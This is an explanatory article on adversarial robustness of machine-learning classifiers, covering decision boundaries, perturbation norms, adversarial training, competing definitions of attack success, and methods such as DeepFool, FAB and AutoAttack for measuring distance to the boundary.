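# Adversarial robustness as the stability of predictions, and what perturbations that change the output show about decision boundaries

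## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the same answer when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. Researchers study it mostly in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as labelling a photograph "cat" or "truck", or an email "spam" or "legitimate". Many classifiers that do very well on ordinary test data are not robust. Someone who knows how such a model computes its answer can usually find a change, often too faint for a person to notice, that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This is a security problem wherever someone gains from the error. A change that alters the answer also shows where, in the space of possible inputs, the model switches from one answer to another.

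### Scores, regions and boundaries

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers, or vector, written x. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. The classifier is a function that takes those 3,072 numbers and returns one raw score for each class, ten in this case. Researchers call the raw scores logits. With $z_k(x)$ for the logit of class k, the prediction is the class whose logit is highest:

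$$f(x) = \arg\max_k \; z_k(x)$$

Neural networks usually pass the logits through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one and so look like probabilities. The softmax preserves their order, so it never changes which class has the highest score.

A function of this kind carves up the whole space of inputs. All the inputs to which the classifier gives the answer "cat" make up the decision region of that class, and this includes a great many vectors that look like no cat, or like nothing at all, since the function returns a highest score for any 3,072 numbers whatever. Two regions meet where their classes tie. The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs at which their logits are equal and no other class scores higher:

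$$B_{ij} = \{\, x : z_i(x) = z_j(x) \ge z_k(x) \text{ for every other class } k \,\}$$

An image is on a decision boundary only if two or more classes tie for the highest score. Suppose a classifier gives an image scores of 4.1 for cat, 3.0 for dog and −2.0 for both frog and truck. The image is not on a decision boundary, because the tie between frog and truck is for third place and doesn't affect the prediction.

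If every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, each decision boundary is a piece of a flat surface, and its equation is easy to write down. For example, if a classifier has two inputs and two classes, with scores $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$, the boundary is the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$. The boundaries of a deep neural network are harder to describe because the network stacks many layers of such sums with non-linear steps in between. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that current mathematics offers no closed-form description of the decision regions for most networks in practical use. People have learned about these boundaries largely by changing inputs and observing when the predicted class changes.

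### How big is a small change?

A perturbation, written δ, is a vector that someone adds to the input, so that the classifier receives x + δ. A perturbation that changes the predicted class is a flip. To call one flip smaller than another we need a measure of size, a norm, and two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_{3072}^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

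The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, in 3,072 dimensions instead of three. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single entry. All the inputs within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around x. Under ℓ2 it is a ball in the everyday sense, and under ℓ∞ it is a cube, because each entry can change by up to ε independently of the others.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight steps on the original scale. A red value of 120, for example, can change to anything from 112 to 128, and the same eight-step limit applies to every colour value in the image. Each change is small, at most about 3% of the full range. But an image with no value near 0 or 255 has 17 permitted settings for each of its 3,072 values, so the ball contains roughly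 10^3780 different images, too many to check one by one.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow quite different changes. Changing every entry by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5, also common for CIFAR-10, would allow only about 2.3 steps of 1/255 per entry if the change were spread evenly over the image, but it would also allow a single colour value to change by 127 steps if nothing else changed. A claim that a model is robust "to perturbations of size ε" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the norm.

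In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified limiting each entry of the perturbation separately by appealing to the precision of the sensor. An image with 8 bits per colour value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to a change that is smaller than this in every entry. A budget of 8/255 is eight times that threshold, so the precision argument does not justify it. It rests instead on the looser idea that people would still see the same picture. Norms capture this idea only roughly, since shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large δ under both norms while the picture looks the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who used the ℓ∞ ball in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, listed better notions of perceptual similarity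 as a task for later research.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, trace the research back to work on spam filters in 2004. Many papers date it to work on image recognition around 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits to an email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Spammers were already misspelling the words that filters looked for and padding their messages with innocent ones.

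Those early results covered filters with simple boundaries. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) extended the attack to any classifier whose score varies smoothly with the input. Its classifiers labelled a file malicious if its score g(x) was positive and legitimate if the score was negative, so the boundary was at g(x) = 0. The attack starts from a malicious file and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, staying within a set distance of the original. It continues past the boundary because a defender could catch a file that had barely crossed by slightly shifting the threshold.

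In the first test, on handwritten digits, the attack turned a "3" into an image that the classifier labelled "7" although it barely resembled one. A more practical test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers distinguished by counting keywords in the file structure. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary. Attackers who had never seen the model did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 samples and attacking that.

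Neural networks were evaded much less often in the same test because the search stalled, even though the boundary was within reach. Far from the boundary, the network's score was almost flat, so the search had too little slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate ones, the search could move again and evasion became far more frequent.

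Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, extended the phenomenon to deep networks and to changes that people cannot see. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Because this problem is impractical to solve exactly for a deep network, they approximated it by using a standard optimisation method (box-constrained L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the wrong label. The changes they found may therefore not be the smallest, so the distances they reported are upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary.

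They ran the search on several networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on two large image networks, AlexNet and QuocNet, and found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. On AlexNet the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps. On MNIST, distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1, nominally about sixteen times as large, left it at 51%. The networks were therefore fragile in particular directions, which an optimiser could find, rather than in general.

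Many of the altered images also caused errors in networks that had a different architecture or were trained on a different part of the data. This counts against the idea that each adversarial example depends on an accident of one training run. Separately trained networks evidently have parts of their decision boundaries in similar positions. Researchers have offered competing explanations for this similarity and for why the boundaries lie so close to ordinary images.

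### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is adversarial training: train the model on perturbed inputs chosen to give it as much trouble as possible. Ordinary training adjusts the model's internal weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the correct class y gets a low score. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each training image with the worst loss anywhere in the ε-ball around it, and wrote the task as

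$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the procedure starts at a random point in the ball and takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the image back whenever it leaves the ball (projected gradient descent, or PGD). It then updates the weights on the images that result, still with their correct labels. The next batch faces an attack on the updated model, so the perturbations keep pace with the boundary as it moves.

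Ordinary training has to place the decision boundary somewhere between the training points, while adversarial training has to fit it between the cubes around those points. A straight line can separate two sets of dots and still cut through the squares drawn around them. Mądry and colleagues argued that adversarial training therefore requires a more complicated boundary and a larger network. Their experiments supported this, as small networks trained against PGD gave the same class for every input.

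Their results on CIFAR-10 show that adversarial training improves robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training. After adversarial training at ε = 8/255, it reached 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The 45.8% figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly throughout the ε-ball, because a better attack might find errors that PGD missed.

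Szegedy and colleagues had mixed adversarial examples into the training data before 2017, but their search for these examples was too slow to use on a large scale. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step along the sign of the gradient, and training on the results cut a digit classifier's error on such one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. One-step training later got a poor reputation because networks could learn to resist the single step but nothing stronger. *Fast is better than free* (Wong et al., 2020) partly restored its reputation by starting the step from a random point within the allowed perturbation range. This method reached 45% robust accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training, while an earlier accelerated method had needed ten hours.

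Researchers now mostly compare robust models on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on every entry. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones and found that recent robust models lose less accuracy on clean images than early ones did. The loss is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

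### Stability as distance

Both the attacks and the training revolve around one quantity, the size of the smallest flip at a given input:

$$r(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \ne f(x) \,\}$$

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the perturbation that attains this minimum as the smallest one that crosses the decision boundary, and a short argument shows why size and distance coincide. Take any flip δ and slide the input along the straight line from x to x + δ. The logits change continuously on the way. The original class leads at the start and another class leads at the end, so at some point in between two classes must tie for the highest score. That point is on the boundary, and it is no further from x than the flip was. Conversely, a perturbation that just reaches the boundary needs only a hair more to land in the neighbouring region, leaving aside the freak case in which two scores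 touch without crossing. (For the same reason a purist would write "infimum" for "minimum".)

No perturbation smaller than r(x), the distance to the nearest boundary, therefore changes the prediction, but some perturbation only slightly larger does. In the toy classifier with the diagonal boundary, the input (0.7, 0.3) belongs to class 1, and the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5). The distance r(x) is thus 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm and about 0.28 in the ℓ2 norm.

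For a real network, nobody can read the distance r(x) off the formula. An attack that changes the prediction gives an upper bound on r(x), since the boundary can be no farther from x than the perturbed point is. A search that finds no such change doesn't give a lower bound, as the earlier example of PDF classifiers with flat scores showed.

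## Stability and correctness are different properties

A classifier f is locally stable at an input x, or ε-robust there, if it gives the same class to every input in the ε-ball around x:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon$$

A model is stable at x within radius ε if the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction is larger than ε. A single perturbation within that radius that changes the prediction makes the model unstable at x, even if almost all random perturbations of that size leave the prediction unchanged.

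The condition does not depend on the true label of x. A classifier that gives every input the same class therefore meets it everywhere, for any ε, but is useless. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) use this example to distinguish "stability", the condition above, from "robustness", which also requires a correct prediction at x. Many other authors use "robust" for both, so readers have to check which one each paper means.

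A classifier can also be correct but unstable. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, trained a one-input classifier on five points: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class, 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. The learned threshold was about 0.695, which classifies all five points correctly but leaves the point at 0.7 only about 0.005 from the boundary.

### No useful classifier is stable everywhere

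For any ε above zero, a classifier that predicts more than one class must be unstable at some inputs. The straight line between any two inputs that it classifies differently crosses a decision boundary, and points close to the crossing on either side get different predictions although they are less than ε apart. A smaller ε narrows the strip of unstable inputs but never removes it.

A certificate proves, for one input, that no perturbation smaller than a stated size changes the prediction, and that size can differ from input to input. The boundary crossing rules out a single ε for the whole input space, but an image far from the boundary can still have a large certificate and an image close to it a small one. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude from limits of this kind that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They also assume that any point in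 the space may turn up as an input, but most vectors of 3,072 numbers look like static, and few people would mind instability that occurred only there.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) avoids the problem by adding an output, ⊥, for inputs that the network cannot certify. The network outputs ⊥ instead of a class in a strip around every boundary, so two inputs within ε of each other never get different classes, but inputs in the strip are left unclassified.

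### Three definitions of a successful attack

If stability ignores the true label, where should the true label come in? Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different answers in the literature. Write c(x) for the true label of x, and suppose that an attacker replaces x with some x′ in the ε-ball. The attack succeeds

- under the **prediction change** definition, if $f(x') \ne f(x)$;
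- under the **corrupted instance** definition, if $f(x') \ne c(x)$;
- under the **error region** definition, if $f(x') \ne c(x')$.

The adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one successful x′ in its ball.

Prediction change is a failure of local stability. The corrupted instance definition requires the classifier to recover the original input's true label from an altered copy. Robust accuracy and adversarial training both use this definition. Only the error region definition compares the model's output with the true label of the altered input.

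Learning theorists also call the corrupted instance version "constant in the ball" and the error region version "exact in the ball" (Gourdeau, 2023, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*). Despite its name, the "constant in the ball" version requires the model to be right at x as well as constant around it, because x is in its own ball.

A classifier can be correct on every input and still have unstable predictions near its decision boundary. Let the input be a single number x, with the true label "positive" for x ≥ 0 and "negative" for x < 0. A perfect classifier has its threshold at exactly 0. At x = 0.05 with ε = 0.1, an attacker can move the input anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. Moving it to −0.02 changes the prediction from positive to negative, but the true label changes too, so both predictions are correct.

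A classifier with its threshold at 0.1 predicts "negative" throughout the ball around x = 0.05 with ε = 0.04, which runs from 0.01 to 0.09. The prediction is stable but wrong at every point. At x = −0.05 with ε = 0.1, the ball runs from −0.15 to 0.05, and the classifier again predicts "negative" throughout. This is correct at x but wrong from 0 upwards.

| Threshold, input and budget | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
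|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect), x = 0.05, ε = 0.1 | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | no attack succeeds |
| 0.1, x = 0.05, ε = 0.04 | no attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| 0.1, x = −0.05, ε = 0.1 | no attack succeeds | no attack succeeds | attack succeeds |

Changing a model's prediction can take a much larger perturbation than making that prediction wrong. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that look at a string of random bits and answer 1 only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 4 bits, and a learning algorithm has settled on a list of 100 bits that includes those 4. The learned rule nearly always answers 0, which is right 15 times out of 16. About half of its 100 bits are off, so by their formula an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the prediction. To cause an error, the attacker only has to turn on whichever of the 4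 true bits are off, which takes 2 flips on average. The true answer becomes 1, but the learned rule still answers 0. A textbook algorithm called FIND-S tends to produce lists that are far too long, like the one in this example.

Under the corrupted instance definition, a constant classifier can even have a lower risk than the true rule. Gourdeau shows this for the same family of rules. If the true rule requires 4 bits to be on and an attacker may flip one, its answer can change when all 4 are on or exactly one is off, so its risk is 5/16. A classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of only 1/16. As the attacker's budget grows, this definition increasingly favours constant answers, and once the ball covers the entire space, a constant classifier has the lowest possible risk.

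Most of the field uses the corrupted instance definition because anyone with a labelled test set can apply it. The error region definition requires the true label at every point of the ball, and nobody has labelled those points. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) suggests using the corrupted instance definition where a wide margin separates the classes, and the error region definition where much of the data lies close to the true boundary. Gourdeau's thesis treats CIFAR-10 as suited to the corrupted instance definition, since boats and dogs look very different. That definition is less clearly suited to handwritten digits, because a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

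### The argument for demanding stability

If a useless classifier can be stable and a perfect one unstable, the demand for stability needs a justification. The usual one is short. The change is too small to alter the true label, and the model was right before it, so a changed answer must be an error. In symbols,

$$c(x') = c(x) = f(x) \ne f(x')$$

Diochnos and colleagues call the premise about the label "truth proximity" and the premise about the model "initial correctness". They add that both hold in some natural settings but not in general.

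Even without perturbation, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Changing the prediction for such an image may correct it, and always does if there are only two classes and the true label stays the same. In that case, stability means that the mistake survives small changes. This is a minor problem on a labelled test set, because researchers can check whether the model was right to begin with. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes this check in its definition by counting a perturbation of zero as adversarial wherever the model is already wrong. When a model is in use, nobody has the label, so the initial prediction is at best probably correct, and whether stability makes it more likely to be correct is an empirical question.

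Truth proximity is the more interesting premise, because for a long time people took it for granted.

### Small changes that alter the true class

An invariance-based adversarial example is a small change to an input that alters its true class but not the model's prediction. In an ordinary adversarial example, only the prediction changes. The classifier with threshold 0.1 has an invariance-based example at x = −0.05, since moving the input to 0.03 changes its true class and leaves the prediction the same.

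*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) considers a simple MNIST digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1) at a threshold of 0.5. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of less than 0.5 rarely affects the rounded image, which makes the classifier highly robust in the ℓ∞ norm. But a change of 0.4 per pixel is enough to add a plainly visible grey stroke to a black background, and the rounding erases it. As a result, a 1 and a 4 that anyone can tell apart may become identical after rounding.

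Jacobsen and colleagues also show that one flaw can cause both kinds of failure. Their classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point is on. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still scores nearly 100% on test data. An attacker can move a point around the outer sphere until so much of its length is in the ignored coordinates that the classifier places it on the inner sphere. The attacker can also move an inner point along the ignored coordinates until it is on the outer sphere, without changing the prediction. A search that started from the inner sphere and looked only for changed predictions would not find the flaw.

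In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether small changes to an image could change the label people gave it. They used 100 random MNIST test digits. For each one, a program searched the training images of other classes for the closest match, rotating, shifting, shearing or resizing them as needed. It then moved the original towards that match as far as the ℓ∞ limit allowed. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

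Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. At ε = 0.3, people gave a new label to 21% of the automated images and 26% of the handmade ones. At ε = 0.4, these rose to 37% and 88%. In a separate test that limited how many pixels could change but not by how much, 55% of the automated images got a new label. On average, those images differed from the originals in only about 26 of 784 pixels.

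Tramèr and colleagues then gave the ε = 0.4 images to a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. For 87% of the MNIST test images, this network provably gives the original label throughout the ball of radius 0.4. On the automated images, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the labels that people now gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's new labels only 12% of the time, which is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. People had switched labels on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even on images that now show a different digit.

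On the images at ε = 0.3 that had changed the label people gave, an ordinarily trained network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network trained against PGD at the same budget never did. The set was small, because only 21 of the 100 automated images had succeeded at that budget. Under an ordinary PGD attack at ε = 0.3, the ranking reverses, and the adversarially trained network scores 92% while the other scores 0%. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the training budget rose.

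A model can ignore what makes a 3 a 3 and still score 99% on the MNIST test set. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the in-between shapes that would expose the problem hardly occur. Crude cues also work better than they should. The number of bright pixels, for example, is fairly predictive of whether an MNIST digit is an 8, though it is presumably a poor guide for digits elsewhere. No ℓ∞ change of 0.4 alters that number much.

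### Is the norm to blame?

Defenders of stability can reply that ε = 0.4 was too large, because a budget of that size lets someone draw a new digit. They would fix this by choosing a smaller ε or a better norm.

The reply is logically correct. Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. It is the distance from x to the true boundary, whereas r(x) is the distance to the model's boundary. If ε is below ε\*(x), truth proximity holds throughout the ball and the argument for stability works. If a model is stable out to a radius larger than ε\*(x), the ball of that radius must contain an invariance-based adversarial example, however the model was trained. The experiment therefore refutes the choice of 0.4 for MNIST, and of 0.3 for many digits, but not the idea of local stability.

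The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is less than a twelfth of 0.4, but even at this size truth proximity holds for most images and not for all. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people attacked images that had fooled the strongest model they could train, which reached 74% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that *RobustBench* uses. From this small study they estimate that people would also score only about 90% on the attacked test set, because the original label no longer fits roughly one image in ten.

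This is the reverse of the MNIST case, where a robust model kept its answer when it should have changed it. On these CIFAR-10 images, the model changed its answer, as many people would have, but the benchmark still counts this as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with computing power and data, and found that it levels off near 90% as well. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but one comes from a few volunteers and the other from a curve extended far beyond any model trained so far.

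Some recent work corrects the definition of an adversarial perturbation instead of adjusting the limit on its size. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* defines adversarial perturbations to exclude any that change the true label, so a perfect classifier has none. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls an attack consistent if it does not change the score that determines the true label. Since the score can change somewhat without changing the label, counting only consistent attacks gives a lower bound on the errors that label-preserving changes can cause. The standard robust error, which counts every attack, gives an upper bound. Researchers can calculate both bounds in a mathematical model, where the true labeling rule is known, but for photographs a person still has to look at the altered image to judge whether its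 label has changed.

Finding a better norm is harder than finding a better ε. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Robustness within an ℓ2 budget of 19 therefore requires the model to keep labeling the image "goldfinch" after the bird is replaced, while a smaller budget gives no protection against the noise. Text has a similar problem because adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

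They also prove that finding a distance aligned with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification problem perfectly. A distance is aligned if, for any image, every image of the same class is closer than every image of a different class. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any new image, since the image would always belong to the class of the nearest example.

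That result weakens the argument for stability less than it seems to, because the argument requires much less than alignment. It only needs a ball that contains no images from other classes, and any norm provides one if ε is small enough for the image in question. A badly fitting norm can't provide a ball that also includes all the harmless changes. The practical difficulty is that ε\*(x) varies from image to image, while benchmarks set one ε for a whole dataset. A 1 that looks almost like a 7 needs a much smaller ε than a 1 that looks nothing like a 7.

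Adversarial training with a conservative ε can still make a network less sensitive to real changes in a digit. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against PGD at ε = 0.2 were more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based attacks at 0.3 and above. Those attacks fall outside the ball that the training was meant to protect, so they don't contradict any claim of stability at 0.2. Rotating and shifting the training digits as well made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with a large perturbation budget still did worse than the undefended one.

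## Measuring the distance from an input to the decision boundary

The boundary distance r(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation of x that changes the model's prediction. The model is stable at x for any ε smaller than r(x) and unstable for any ε larger than it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance. For a deep network, researchers can usually only bound it, with attacks giving an upper bound and proofs giving a lower bound.

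### Linear classifiers

Suppose a two-class classifier computes one score, s = w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds one weight per input entry, and b is a constant. It predicts "positive" if s is above zero and "negative" if s is below, so its decision boundary is at s = 0. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its entry. The input therefore reaches the boundary when w·δ = −s.

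The cheapest way of doing this depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, a perturbation of a given length changes the score most when it points along w, and the change is then its length times ‖w‖₂ (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Under ℓ∞, the best an attacker can do is to change every entry by the full permitted amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by that amount times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Dividing the score by what one unit of perturbation can achieve gives the two distances:

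$$r_2(x) = \frac{|s|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty(x) = \frac{|s|}{\|w\|_1}$$

Suppose the input is a CIFAR-10 image, all 3,072 weights are either +0.02 or −0.02, and the score is 1. Then ‖w‖₂ is 0.02 × √3072, or about 1.11, and the ℓ2 distance is about 0.90. ‖w‖₁ is 0.02 × 3072 = 61.44, so the ℓ∞ distance is about 0.0163, or 4.2/255. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move the score by 1.93, from 1 to −0.93, and so it flips the prediction. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move the score by only 0.55. The same classifier is therefore unstable at this image under one standard budget and stable under the other. (The formulas let pixels leave their legal range. If many pixels are already black or white and can't move the way the attacker needs, the true distance is somewhat larger.)

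The score alone does not determine the distance, because doubling every weight and the constant b doubles the score without moving the boundary. For the same reason, the logit margin of a neural network is only a rough substitute for boundary distance.

With more than two classes, the leading class c has a separate boundary with each rival k, and the distance is the smallest of

$$\frac{z_c(x) - z_k(x)}{\|w_c - w_k\|}$$

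over all rivals, with the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm in the denominator as before. The nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up. If "cat" leads "dog" by 1 point and "truck" by 2, but the weight differences have lengths of 1 and 4, then the dog boundary is at distance 1 and the truck boundary at 0.5. The smallest flip turns the cat into a truck.

### Upper bounds from attacks

For a deep network, the size of any perturbation that an attack finds to change the predicted class is an upper bound on r(x). Bisection easily tightens this bound along a given direction. It tests the point halfway between x and the perturbed input, keeps a half whose ends have different classes, and repeats. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the original perturbation's length. But the boundary may be much closer in another direction, and no attack can try them all.

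Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues distinguish two search problems that people often conflate. The first is to find the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The second is to find the perturbation within a fixed radius ε that raises the loss most. PGD, the attack used in adversarial training, approximately solves the second problem and does not favor smaller perturbations within that radius. The size of the perturbation it finds can therefore be a poor estimate of the distance to the boundary, even when the attack succeeds.

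Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found that the versions of PGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular software package, continue after the class has changed and use the entire budget, which can overstate the distance to the boundary. They instead took one small PGD step at a time and stopped as soon as the prediction changed. They then ran a second attack designed to find small perturbations, and kept the smaller of the two results for each image.

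DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, goes after the smallest perturbation directly by treating the network as a linear classifier over and over again. Write g_k(x) = z_c(x) − z_k(x) for the lead of the original class c over rival k. Close to the current point, this lead is approximately linear, and its gradient ∇g_k plays the part of the weights. The attack then repeats four steps:

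1. Compute the lead and its gradient for every rival class.
2. Pick the rival with the smallest ratio g_k / ‖∇g_k‖₂, which would be the distance to its boundary if the network were linear.
3. Move to that approximate boundary by adding $-\,g_k \nabla g_k / \|\nabla g_k\|_2^2$.
4. Check the prediction. If it has not changed, start again from the new point.

Suppose the input is a single number x, the lead is g(x) = x² − 1, and the starting point is x = 2. The boundary is at x = 1, so the true distance is 1. At x = 2, the lead is 3 and the slope is 4, so the first step is 0.75 and arrives at 1.25. The second step arrives at 1.025 and the third at about 1.0003. The steps in this example approach the boundary without crossing it, which is why DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation slightly, typically by 2%. The lengthened perturbation is about 1.02 long and does cross. In general, the first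 linear estimate, here 0.75, is not a reliable upper or lower bound on the distance. Only the final change in the prediction proves a bound, which is that the distance is at most about 1.02.

In thousands of dimensions, DeepFool can also drift away from the boundary nearest to the original image, because each step aims at the boundary nearest to the current point. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, corrects for this. It linearises the boundary in the same way, but pulls each step towards the point on the approximate boundary that is closest to the original, and it accounts for the valid pixel range when computing the step. After crossing the boundary, FAB moves part of the way back towards the original image and continues the search from there, keeping the smallest perturbation it has found that changes the prediction. It works for the ℓ∞ norm as well as for ℓ2.

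AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines FAB with three other attacks to measure robust accuracy at a fixed ε. Many published defences had looked strong only because their inventors tested them with a badly tuned attack, so the aim was a test with nothing to tune. Two of its parts are versions of PGD that shorten their own steps when progress stalls. One version raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. That loss has a known flaw: if a network's logits are very large, the softmax rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. A defender could cause this by multiplying all logits by 1,000, which would not move the boundary at all. The other version therefore uses a loss that such scaling leaves unchanged,

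$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where y is the true class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The remaining part, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

FAB matters less for testing robustness within a given ball than for measuring distance, because any perturbation inside the ball that changes the prediction counts, whatever its size. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB from its tests because it was much less effective than the other attacks.

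Even AutoAttack yields only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, the second entry is the first-place network with an added component, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. A later attack used a smooth stand-in for the component when computing gradients, and robust accuracy fell to 42.25%. That is slightly below the best known value for the network without MeanSparse, 42.66%, so the whole apparent gain may have come from making the boundary harder to find.

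### Lower bounds from proofs

A lower bound has to rule out every flip within some radius, including the ones that no attack would find. The simplest method limits how fast the lead can shrink. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If the lead g_k has Lipschitz constant L_k, it cannot fall to zero within a distance of g_k(x)/L_k, and so

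$$r(x) \;\ge\; \min_{k \ne c} \frac{g_k(x)}{L_k}$$

For a linear classifier, L_k is the norm of the weight difference, and the bound equals the exact distance. For a deep network, it is hard to find a small L_k that is still valid. Multiplying together each layer's maximum stretch gives a valid constant, but it is usually far too large to be useful, because a real network rarely stretches the same direction by the maximum in every layer. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, and a lead of 5 certifies a radius of only 0.005. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* gets useful certificates from such constants by keeping them small during training.

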